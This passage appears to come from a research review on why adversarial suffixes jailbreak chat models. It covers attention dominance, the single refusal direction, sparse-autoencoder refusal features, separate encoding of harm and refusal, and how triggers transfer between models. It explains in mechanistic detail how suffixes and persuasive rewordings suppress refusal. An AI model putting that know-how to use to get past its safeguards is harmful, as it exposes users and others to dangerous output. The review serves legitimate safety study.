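The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. If a head's score is high on 80% of harmful requests and on 30% of harmless ones, the overlap is 0.3 for the high scores plus 0.2 for the low ones, or 0.5. The researchers used 0.5 as their cut-off. They selected heads that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, then kept those whose scores also shifted when an attack was present.

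One group of attention heads in the early layers responded to harmful requests but became much less active under attack, and the words the attacker had added caused the drop. Another group, in the middle layers, responded even more strongly under attack than without it. Even in successful jailbreaks, the middle layers still showed substantial activity of the kind that normally accompanies refusal.

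When Yin and colleagues suppressed 8 of the early heads, with no attack in the prompt, the share of normally refused requests that the model answered rose from 0% to over 95%. Each of these models has 1,024 heads. Removing the middle-layer heads weakened the activity associated with refusal in the middle layers, so these heads seem to be one of its main sources.

This supports part of the attention explanation. In both studies, the text the attacker adds changes what attention delivers near the end of the prompt, and that change can be enough to prevent a refusal. But the loss seems to be selective. Some heads kept responding to the harm or responded more, which is hard to reconcile with the suffix simply overwhelming everything else. The loss also occurred in early layers, while Ben-Tov and colleagues' correlation comes from layer 20 of 26. The two results may reflect different stages of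 the same process, or Gemma and Llama may differ.

Yin and colleagues defined the early group of heads partly by its drop under successful attacks, so it is no surprise that such attacks suppress these heads. The heads' location and the effect of suppressing them are more informative. The comparison also left out failed attacks, so we can't tell whether those suppress the same heads just as much. Yin and colleagues claim only that suppressing the heads is sufficient for a jailbreak, since real attacks may also use other pathways.

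The dominance score's main gap is that it ignores direction. If we rotate every vector in the earlier example by 90 degrees, the suffix contributes (−1, 3), the request (0.5, 0.5) and the rest (−0.5, 0.5). The total becomes (−1, 4), but the shares are still 13/17, 1.5/17 and 2.5/17. If the first coordinate measured readiness to refuse, its total would have fallen from 4 to −1. Two suffixes can therefore be equally dominant and have opposite effects on refusal, so dominance alone can't explain why a model complies. For example, a long, forceful plea to refuse might also dominate the template tokens.

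Later work suggests that the direction in which a suffix moves the model's activations matters. The researchers who studied attention sinks found that the sinks gradually reduce the model's tendency to refuse from layer to layer, measured along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the property of suffixes most strongly linked to transfer was how far they move the model's activations away from that direction.

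Model size is another limit. Gemma2-2B is tiny by current standards. Yin and colleagues also made a preliminary check on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but they had too few successful attacks on it to conclude much. Larger models may combine the suffix and the request differently, especially if their developers have trained them to refuse at any point in a reply.

Researchers could use Ben-Tov and colleagues' collection of suffixes to separate the size of a suffix's effect from its direction. They could measure each suffix's dominance and how far it pushes the template tokens away from refusal, then compare suffixes with an equal push. If the more dominant ones were still more universal, dominance would matter in its own right; otherwise, it would be just the means by which a suffix delivers its push.

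## A single internal direction that governs refusal

A suffix's dominance doesn't determine whether the model will refuse. Arditi and colleagues proposed that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's space of hidden representations. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, weakening this direction made the models answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

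If one direction controls refusal, universal triggers are much easier to understand. Requests about weapons, fraud and malware have little in common, but if whether the model refuses them depends on one number, a suffix only has to lower that number. The same change would then work for every request, which would explain how a short suffix can exceed the limit that Fort's rule implies.

### Measuring readiness to refuse

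To find the direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the hidden representation $a$ at a chosen layer, at one of the last tokens before the reply, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}.$$

Suppose the model's representations of harmful requests average (5, 4) and those of harmless requests average (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A representation's component along this direction is its projection, which is 6.2 for the harmful average and 1.2 for the harmless one. Suppose also that the model refuses any request whose projection is above 3.

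Two harmful requests at (5, 5) and (6, 3) project to 7 and 6, and the model refuses both. A suffix that shifts each representation by (−4, −3) lowers the projections by 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, to 2.2 and 1.2, and the model answers both. The same suffix would work on any request whose projection starts below 7.8. A request at (8, 5) starts at 8.8 and ends at 4, so the model would still refuse it.

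The example assumes that the suffix shifts every request by the same amount. In a real model the shift depends on the request, so a suffix can be universal only if its shift is fairly consistent and the direction is shared across requests.

Arditi and colleagues did an early test of one suffix on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. The suffix reduced the alignment of harmful requests with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. With the suffix present, the attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction attended less to the request and more to the suffix. The researchers acknowledged that one suffix on one model couldn't support a general explanation.

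### What predicts success on a new request

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They used greedy coordinate gradient to find 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, and repeated this on four models. They tried every suffix on the 99 other requests, which gave 990,000 attempts per model. An automated judge scored the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000. The researchers call any success beyond the original request or model "transfer", but most of their results concern universality, meaning that a suffix works on other requests to the same model.

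They measured four things that might predict success:

- Refusal connectivity is the projection of the request onto the refusal direction with no suffix, such as 7 for the first request in the example.
- Suffix push is how far the suffix lowers that projection, or 4.8 in the example.
- Orthogonal shift is the size of the change at right angles to the refusal direction. The example suffix moves each request by 5 in total, of which 4.8 is along the direction, so the orthogonal shift is $\sqrt{5^2 - 4.8^2} = 1.4$.
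- Semantic similarity is how alike the new request and the original one are in meaning.

The researchers entered the first three quantities into a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of success (the log-odds) from a weighted sum. It also allowed for some requests being easier, and some suffixes stronger, for other reasons. Each coefficient in the table is the change in log-odds when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. The last two columns show the fitted equation's results for a typical request and suffix, with the other quantities at their averages.

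| Model | Suffix push | Refusal connectivity | Orthogonal shift | Success at average push | Success at one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.05 | −1.29 | 0.29 | 2.9% | 39% |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.45 | −4.85 | −0.78 | 0.7% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.61 | −1.38 | −0.28 | 0.06% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.06 | −0.18 | 0.53 | 0.14% | 0.4% |

Suffix push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity was stronger. All the coefficients were statistically significant except the −0.18 for Llama 3.2. Together the measured quantities accounted for 69% of the variation in suffix success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2, so whether a suffix works on Llama 3.2 depends mostly on factors that weren't measured.

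The signs fit the threshold picture, in which a request's final position is its starting point minus the push, so a higher start should hurt the attack and a larger push should help it. But when Ball and colleagues used refusal connectivity as the only predictor, it had a significant effect only on Vicuna. Perhaps requests that start higher can also be pushed further, and the larger push cancels out the disadvantage. Vicuna also answers some harmful requests without any suffix. These count as successes for every suffix, which may exaggerate the starting point's importance on that model.

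Orthogonal shift predicted success on all four models when it was the only predictor. In the joint regression its effect was much smaller, and it was negative on two models. This is good evidence that the direction of the change matters more than its size. If size mattered more, suffixes that moved the representation far in any direction should have done well.

Semantic similarity between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in suffix transfer on any model, so a suffix found for one request was only slightly more likely to work on another with a similar meaning. We'd expect this if suffixes act on a quantity that all harmful requests share, but it is harder to explain if they supply content suited to a topic.

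The researchers also tried suffixes from one model on another. When they used Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen, a larger push again predicted success, with a coefficient of 1.34. When they used Qwen suffixes on Llama 3.2, too few attacks succeeded for any factor to be statistically significant.

The regression can't show that the push causes the success. The push is also measured shortly before the reply begins, when the opening of the reply may already be nearly determined. If so, a low projection is partly a sign that the model is about to comply, and we would expect it to correlate with success. In their work on dominance, Ben-Tov and colleagues controlled for this problem by looking only at attacks that had ended in refusal, and found that the more universal suffixes were still more dominant. The same control for suffix push would show whether it measures something about the suffix beyond the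 outcome of the attack.

### What suffixes do to finer-grained features

A single projection can't tell us why it fell. The model might no longer register that the request is harmful, or it might register the harm and fail to act on it. Sparse autoencoders can help here by splitting a hidden representation into smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each representation $z$ as

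$$z = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed vector called a feature, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error. There are many more features than numbers in $z$, but training penalises activity, so only a few are active at once. Researchers can then look at which texts activate each feature and guess what it stands for. One might respond to mentions of explosives and another to apologies.

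Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They started with the features closest to the refusal direction at each layer. They then kept the 20 of these with the largest estimated effect on whether the reply begins with "I", the first word of many refusals. They did this separately for each of seven categories of harmful request.

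Seven features in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared in the sets for all seven categories. Weakening these shared features led to harmful replies in every category, and did so more effectively than weakening the features specific to a category. Yeo and colleagues therefore treat the shared features as refusal features and the rest as features for particular harms. The harm features evidently help activate the refusal features, since weakening them reduced the refusal features' activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Weakening random sets with 100 times as many features reduced it by only 5% and 19%.

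When the researchers added suffixes to harmful requests, the activity of the refusal features fell by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word marking the request as fiction caused most of the drop. With that word present, also weakening the harm features had little further effect. The researchers infer that some suffix words affect the refusal features in much the same way as weakening the harm features does. But the two could also act by different routes, because once a suffix has removed most of the refusal activity, any second intervention has little left to remove.

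These suffixes were readable phrases that framed the request as fiction or satire. Yeo and colleagues had found greedy coordinate gradient ineffective on both models, although Ben-Tov and colleagues used it to find working suffixes for the same two model families. The result provides little evidence about gibberish suffixes, because strings of word fragments lack the fictional framing that would understandably lead a model to treat a request differently.

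They also studied harmful requests that someone had reworded to look innocent. Relative to a blunt version of the same request, successful rewordings reduced the activity of the refusal features by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama, compared with 18% and 10% for failed ones. In the successful cases, the harm features changed less than the refusal features, by 49% in Gemma and 10% in Llama. In Llama at least, the attacks seem to have worked mostly by suppressing refusal, leaving the signs of harm nearly intact.

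### One direction or several

Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something a language model can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared eleven kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computing a separate direction for each from 32 prompts that should be declined and 32 that should be answered. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

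A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If a suffix pushes a representation back by 4.8 along one direction and changes nothing else, it also pushes the representation back by 2.4 along a direction 60 degrees from the first. One suffix can therefore have much of the same effect along separate directions. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 also suggests that the directions share substantial structure.

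Strengthening any of the eleven directions had nearly the same result. In Gemma, refusals rose to 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones. The wording of the refusals differed, with one direction producing mentions of illegality and another producing remarks about not being human. The researchers conclude that the directions act like a single control over whether the model refuses, but differ in how they make it refuse.

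After Joad and colleagues erased the direction for safety refusals, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in categories unrelated to safety. For most categories, erasing the direction computed from that category alone ended fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed set. Erasing a direction computed from all eleven categories together ended 70% to 87% of them, depending on the model. So one direction can capture most of refusal, but it has to be averaged over many categories.

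The variety of refusal directions matters less for suffix triggers, because these triggers have to defeat refusals of harmful requests, and the directions for those refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. A finding about harmful requests alone is a stronger challenge to the idea of a single direction. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal of harmful requests, and these families form cones with several dimensions.

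Even so, a universal trigger could work if refusal depended on several directions, as long as there were few enough for one shift to act on all of them. Universal perturbations of images are a precedent, since a small subspace partly explains them. If refusal occupied hundreds of unrelated directions, one for each topic, a suffix that worked on most requests would be much more surprising.

### Judging harm and refusing

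Researchers usually find the refusal direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. That difference could reflect either the harmfulness of the requests or the model's refusal, because chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests and answer nearly all of the harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

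They compared hidden representations at the last token of the user's message and at the last template token, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. At the end of the user's message, the representation of a harmful request that the model went on to answer usually resembled those of other harmful requests. By the last template token, it resembled those of harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Judgement of harm seems to come first, and the decision to refuse forms largely at the template tokens. Removing those tokens lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3.

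To test causally whether the two directions both represent harm, Zhao and colleagues gave the model harmless requests and asked it to answer "Certainly" if they could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Pushing the representations along a harm direction, computed at the end of the user's message, made the model start answering "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If both directions represented harm, both pushes should have changed the answer. The test needed a question where "Certainly" meant harm because, in ordinary use, either push could make the model refuse a harmless request.

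The researchers then measured harm and refusal scores in successful jailbreaks. Suffixes found by greedy coordinate gradient generally lowered the refusal score, while the harm score sometimes stayed high. A detector based only on the harm score flagged 91% to 100% of the successful suffix attacks, depending on the model. It flagged only 42% to 75% of attacks that used persuasive language, some of which led the model to represent the request as harmless. If harmless requests with the same suffixes also registered as harmful, the suffix results would be weaker evidence, because the detector might be reacting to the gibberish.

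These results change what the refusal direction explains, but they help explain why one suffix can work on many requests. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm directions varied between categories of risk, while the refusal directions were more alike. A suffix that acts at the later refusal stage can therefore work despite most of the differences between requests. It doesn't have to make the model represent a request for a weapon and a request for malware as harmless. The results also fit those of Yin and colleagues, who found that some attention heads kept responding to harm during successful attacks.

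### What safety training contributes

All of this evidence comes from models that developers trained to refuse. The training rewards the same kind of response to thousands of different requests, so it may be what makes refusal depend on a single direction that suffixes can exploit. In that case, we would learn from the refusal direction about a common method of safety training, but little about language models in general.

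Wallace and colleagues found triggers that made GPT-2 write racist text. GPT-2 wasn't trained to refuse requests, so these triggers can't have worked by suppressing refusal. The same is true of their triggers for classifiers, which don't refuse anything. The refusal direction can explain only suffix triggers on chat models.

Safety training probably didn't create the refusal direction from nothing. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and others (2024), who found that models without chat training already refused a substantial number of requests, and that refusal directions from chat models also worked on them. This suggests that training strengthens something already present. Yeo and colleagues' results also suggest this, because their sparse autoencoders came from models without safety training but had features that captured refusal in the chat versions. However, recent training text may contain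 refusals written by earlier chatbots, and GPT-2's training text in 2019 could not have.

A broader version of the explanation could still cover GPT-2. If a model represents hostility or a topic along a few shared directions, a trigger could shift the model's representations along them, as a suffix shifts them away from refusal. To test this, researchers would have to find such a direction in GPT-2 without using any triggers, then check whether the triggers move representations along it more than shuffled versions of the same tokens do.

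### How the direction relates to attention

Attention adds up contributions from different sources, so the projection of its output onto the refusal direction is the sum of the contributions' separate projections. If the attention and direction explanations describe two stages of one process, this sum connects them exactly within a layer.

Suppose that without a suffix the request contributes 5 along the refusal direction and everything else contributes 1, for a total of 6. A suffix could lower this to 2 in either of these ways:

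- It takes attention away from the request, whose contribution shrinks to 1, and adds nothing along the direction itself.
- It leaves the request's contribution at 5 and adds −4 of its own.

The push is 4 in both cases, so the measurements by Ball and colleagues don't distinguish them. The first case is the crowding out that the attention explanation describes. The second case would require a suffix whose own content opposes refusal.

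Two findings are evidence for crowding out. The attention heads that Arditi and colleagues studied shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. In an example from Ben-Tov and colleagues, the request's share of the attention output at the last template token began to fall in the early layers of Gemma2-2B, well before the suffix became dominant.

Some evidence supports the second case too. Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured dominance along a fixed direction, the average difference between successful and failed attacks, and found that it was related to universality in a similar way. If suffixes only displaced the request, there would be no reason for their own contributions to point in a common direction. But the researchers didn't establish that this is the refusal direction. They list as open questions how their results relate to earlier work on directions and what role the MLPs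 play. The MLPs could also change the projection after attention does.

Many jailbreaks seem to involve losing the refusal signal, while extreme dominance seems more particular to optimised suffixes. The handwritten jailbreaks that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested were much less dominant than the optimised suffixes, and persuasive rewording can weaken refusal by changing how the model judges the request. For optimised suffixes, a two-stage process is the most plausible reading of the evidence so far.

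To test this, researchers could restore the refusal component at the template tokens to its value for the plain request while the model processes a successful attack, leaving the attention weights unchanged. If the model then refused under nearly every suffix, dominance would matter mainly because it weakens refusal along this direction. If many attacks still worked, the suffixes would also work through some other mechanism.

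## Attempts to carry triggers from one model to another

Most experiments on attention and the refusal direction study one model at a time. If safety training gives different models a similar way of refusing, a suffix that defeats one should often defeat others. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported such transfer in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They found suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open chat models, and tried them on commercial chatbots whose weights they couldn't see. The suffixes succeeded on up to 84% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of those to Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% of those to Anthropic's Claude. They also reported harmful output from open models, including Llama-2-Chat.

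Success rates in the original report ranged from about 2% to 84%, but many researchers afterward came to believe that suffix triggers transfer widely.

### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested the belief that triggers transfer between models, using 13 open models from eight families. They later retitled their paper *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, which suits the paper better because it doesn't rule out triggers that transfer.

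They used 21 sources, each a single model or a group of up to four. They ran the search three times for each source, which gave 63 triggers. Every search used the same 25 harmful requests and had a limit of 24 hours. They used Llama-Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, to judge the replies. The main measure was the change in attack success rate when the trigger was added, so a rise from 8% to 48% counts as 40 points.

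Triggers from the groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues transferred to some models but not others. The average change was zero on several models trained with preference optimisation. Llama-2-Chat was among the models the triggers did not transfer to, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report.

Triggers found by searching on a pair of preference-optimised models, such as the two Starling models, failed on the others. Triggers also failed to carry over between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, whereas the racist trigger for GPT-2 had worked on a larger version of that model.

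### Two ways of training a model to refuse

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good replies and train the model to imitate them. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the reply. To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests with refusals as the replies.

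In preference optimisation, the model learns from comparisons between replies. People, or another model, choose the better of two replies to the same request. In one common version, developers use these choices to train a scoring model $r$, for which

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

If a refusal scores 3 and a harmful answer scores 0, the refusal should win about 95% of comparisons. The developers then train the chat model to write replies that score highly. Other versions skip the scoring model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons.

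Preference optimisation can penalise a harmful answer directly, whereas supervised fine-tuning only shows the model what to write. Models trained with preference optimisation have usually had supervised fine-tuning first. The effect of preference optimisation doesn't necessarily reach far into the reply, since Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens in models including Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its advantage may be that it makes the model much more likely to open with a refusal.

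To study the difference, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned some models without preference optimisation. One was SelfAlign-7B, which has the same base model as Llama2-7B-Chat. Another, Saferpaca-7B, was trained on 20,000 general instructions and 2,000 about safety. A third, DistilLlama2-7B, gave fewer harmful replies to plain requests than the preference-optimised Starling-7B-β, on average across several benchmarks.

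These three models appeared safe before the attack, but triggers reached high success rates on all of them within the first few steps of the search. The search was much slower on Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, and the triggers it found had a small effect on average, which varied widely between triggers. A model's refusal of plain requests therefore does not reliably predict how it will respond to a trigger.

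Transfer followed the same pattern. For each model, Meade and colleagues reported the best result from any other source model. Even the best source had almost no effect on Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, so the others must have failed too. Transfer to Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B was high, but reporting only the best source makes transfer look more reliable than it would be for a typical trigger. Meade and colleagues consider a change of about 20 points substantial, because most triggers achieved about 50 points or less even on the model used to find them.

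Within the fine-tuned models, the triggers were quite universal. They worked on new requests from the same collection and almost as well on requests for hate speech, arguments on controversial topics and advice on fraud. The effect was smaller on a benchmark called Q-Harm, perhaps partly because it includes harmless questions, such as which country the Dutch inhabit, that are unlikely to get a harmful answer with any trigger.

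Something other than preference optimisation may protect the resistant models. Llama 2's developers presumably used far more safety data than was used for the small fine-tuned models, and they may have included attacks among the training requests. A fairer test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same requests, using preference optimisation for only one of them.

### Weak search or no shared structure

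A trigger's failure on a new model is informative only if the trigger worked on the model used to find it. Many triggers found on preference-optimised models didn't work even on those models. For example, two of the three found on Llama2-13B-Chat produced no harmful reply to any of the 25 requests used in the search. If such a trigger also fails on the 7B version, that isn't evidence that the two sizes refuse in different ways.

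A trigger that rarely works on one model is hardly more useful for testing whether another model shares its mechanism than a trigger that never works. Suppose a trigger succeeds on 4% of requests to one model, and a second model processes every request in the same way. In 25 requests to the second model, the expected number of successes is one, and the chance of none is about 36%. Zero successes would therefore be weak evidence about whether the models share a mechanism.

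A programming error probably didn't cause the failures. To check their code, Meade and colleagues repeated some of Zou and colleagues' experiments and got similar results for Vicuna-7B. But a correct implementation can still miss good strings, because the loss that guides the search is an imperfect measure of what a suffix can do. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, for example, some suffixes failed on the request they had been fitted to but worked on other requests to the same model.

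Triggers from Vicuna and the other fine-tuned models are better evidence because they worked well on the models where the researchers found them, so their failure on Llama2-7B-Chat can't be due to an unsuccessful search. Llama 2 may lack the structure these triggers exploit, or it may have the same structure but refuse more firmly.

The refusal direction can illustrate the second possibility. Suppose two models both refuse any request whose projection onto that direction is above 3. A harmful request has a projection of 6 in the first model and 10 in the second. If a suffix lowers the projection by 4 in both, the first model drops to 2 and complies, while the second drops to 6 and still refuses. An experimenter who counts only harmful replies would record no transfer, even though the suffix shifted both projections equally. A search on the first model is also unlikely to find a stronger suffix,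 because the loss is already low once that model is almost certain to comply.

On this account, a suffix strong enough to work on a resistant model should often transfer to a weaker one, while suffixes from the weaker model should usually fail on the resistant one. Meade and colleagues couldn't test this well because they had few triggers that worked on resistant models.

Using a much larger collection of suffixes, Ball and colleagues found that those from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the more resistant model, transferred better to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 than Qwen suffixes did to Llama. Their comparison included only requests that the target model refused without a suffix. Preference optimisation doesn't always prevent transfer, since the developers of both models used it.

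The asymmetry may simply reflect Qwen's vulnerability to many different strings. Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with suffixes optimized on it. Testing random strings of the same length would show how much of the transfer comes from this general weakness.

Llama suffixes seem to work on Qwen in much the same way as Qwen's own suffixes. A larger push away from refusal predicted success for both sets, and a request's starting position along the refusal direction mattered about equally for both. But the measured factors explained only 35% of the variation in the Llama suffixes' success, about half as much as for Qwen's own.

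This explains what a suffix has to do in Qwen, but not why a suffix chosen for its effect on Llama should push Qwen away from refusal at all. Researchers could test whether the two models respond alike by measuring how far each suffix pushes both of them away from refusal. If the suffixes that push Llama furthest also tended to push Qwen furthest, that would be evidence of shared structure, even where the replies showed no transfer.

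### Tokenisers, system messages and judges

Some differences between models could block transfer without revealing much about how they refuse. One is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The same trigger text may become different tokens on a new model. One tokeniser might split "sphericalitionally", from the flat-Earth trigger, into "spherical" and "itionally", and another might split it into four pieces. The second model would then receive embeddings that were not tested in the search.

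*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that transfer depends heavily on tokenisers. The researchers searched for suffixes that make reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, produce unnecessary text. They found the suffixes on Llama and Qwen models, using arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and tried them on o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Both sets of suffixes lengthened the output of the OpenAI models. In another case, suffixes from Qwen added 260 tokens and those from Llama added none. The researchers attribute such differences to how well the tokenisers match.

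That is plausible, but models with matching tokenisers often also come from the same developer and have similar training data. Transfer is also easier with this target, because the suffix doesn't have to overcome a refusal. A model may even write more in response to any string of gibberish, by generating possible interpretations of it, so a comparison with random suffixes is needed here too.

Differences between tokenisers can't explain the main failures that Meade and colleagues found. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 share a tokeniser, as do Llama2-7B-Chat and the study's version of Vicuna-7B, which was built on the Llama 2 base model. Zou and colleagues had their highest success rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokeniser differs from Vicuna's, so a mismatch may weaken a trigger but doesn't always stop it from working.

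The system message, which the model receives before the user's request, is another possible confounder. Meade and colleagues gave Llama 2 and Starling a long message that tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Vicuna and Guanaco got a short one that asks for helpful, detailed and polite answers. When a suffix found on Vicuna was tried on Llama 2, it therefore had to overcome an explicit safety instruction that was absent during the search.

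The same study contains evidence that the system message doesn't fully explain the difference. The Gemma models resisted transferred triggers without a system message, and SelfAlign-7B and the other models that Meade and colleagues fine-tuned were easy to attack even with Llama 2's message. Llama 2's long message could still account for part of the difference, so it would be worth running the Vicuna triggers on Llama 2 with Vicuna's message.

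The choice of judge affects the size of the results more than their pattern. Meade and colleagues also scored the replies with a word list that Zou and colleagues had used, counting a reply as a refusal if it contained any of the listed phrases. Besides obvious phrases such as "I'm sorry", the list includes "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A model that gives full instructions for a crime and mentions that it is illegal would count as having refused, so this method can miss real successes as well as count false ones.

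Llama-Guard classifies the content of the reply instead, but Meade and colleagues note that they didn't check whether harmful replies were relevant or useful, so some of their successes may be overstated. The zeros are unlikely to be due to Llama-Guard missing harmful text, because it recorded large increases on the fine-tuned models.

### Shared training data where transfer succeeds

OpenAI used preference optimisation for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so based on the pattern in the open models, they should have resisted suffixes from Vicuna, but they didn't. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna may therefore have learned when and how to refuse by imitating the same model that the suffixes later worked on.

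Among classifiers, the word "nobody" misled even an SNLI model that Wallace and colleagues hadn't used in the search, presumably because it had learned the same accidental pattern from the same dataset. Perhaps suffixes that transfer from Vicuna to ChatGPT exploit similar patterns in ChatGPT's replies, on which Vicuna was trained. If so, transfer would show that one model had copied another, and it would be weak evidence that language models in general converge on the same way of refusing.

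The success rates on commercial chatbots only partly support this explanation. The rate for PaLM-2 was 18 percentage points below the best result for the GPT models, and the rate for Claude was another 64 points lower. Neither PaLM-2 nor Claude has a known connection to Vicuna's training conversations, so something other than ChatGPT's data must explain the larger gap between them. The strength of safety training is an obvious candidate, and commercial services may also run filters that block a request before the model answers it.

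Results for the open models are similarly mixed. Triggers transferred well to Koala, whose training data included ChatGPT conversations. But they hardly transferred to Starling-7B-β, which its developers made by applying preference optimisation to OpenChat, a model that had also learned from ChatGPT conversations. Vicuna-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat, which have the same base model, show that sharing the much larger body of text used to train a base model isn't enough for transfer either.

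DistilLlama2-7B is the closest parallel to Vicuna because, as its name indicates, it learned by imitating a Llama 2 chat model, much as Vicuna imitated ChatGPT. If shared refusals were enough for transfer, triggers found on DistilLlama2-7B should have worked on Llama2-7B-Chat. But triggers from the 21 source models, including DistilLlama2-7B, had at most a slight effect on Llama2-7B-Chat.

This is evidence against shared data being enough to explain transfer, though it could still make transfer more likely. A model can copy the wording of another model's refusals without refusing as firmly, so a suffix just strong enough to work on the copy would fail on the original. In 2023, ChatGPT may have been close enough to Vicuna in firmness for shared data to help suffixes transfer, while Llama 2 may have been too firm.

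To separate the two factors, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model, each on refusals from a different chatbot, then find suffixes on each copy and test them on all the chatbots. If shared data matters, suffixes should work better on the chatbot their source copy imitated than on others that are equally hard to attack. The suffixes would need to be similarly strong on their own source copies, because otherwise a suffix's strength could be mistaken for evidence that two models are closely related.

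## Similarity between models as a predictor of transfer

Shared training data and the firmness of a model's refusals explain only some of the successes and failures of transfer. Angell and colleagues propose a more general cause: a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input, so two models that represent inputs similarly should share the flaw. If so, we should be able to predict how well jailbreaks will transfer between any two models by measuring how similarly they represent harmless text.

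### Why separately trained models might converge

The idea comes from a broader claim by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are the images and sentences that networks are trained on.

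"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that models' representations converge, partly because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so broad training leaves models less room to differ. Larger models should also get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which rules out many complicated ways of fitting the same data. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Better language models also represented captions in ways that more closely resembled how vision models represented the matching images.

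For an idealised world, Huh and colleagues can prove that models converge. They consider a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. At its optimum, the dot product of two observations' vectors equals their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

$$f(x_a) \cdot f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c.$$

Suppose red things appear in 10% of all scenes and in 40% of scenes with a fire engine. The ratio is 4, so the dot product is log 4 plus the constant. If photographs and captions both record every scene completely, the percentages are the same in both, so a vision model and a language model learn the same dot products.

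Real captions leave things out. People seldom mention that a fire engine is red, so the ratio could be much lower than 4 in text. The proof assumes a one-to-one correspondence between events and observations, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge fails for real data. For example, a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". But they found that more detailed captions brought the two kinds of model closer together, as the theory would suggest.

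Other researchers dispute that the models converge on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated, partly because it depends on that one-to-one assumption. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations.

The explanation of transfer only requires that models resemble one another, regardless of who is right about reality. Two language models could be similar just because they share much of their training text. But spurious alignment would be a problem, since a similarity score that is high by accident shouldn't predict anything about jailbreaks.

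### Counting shared neighbours

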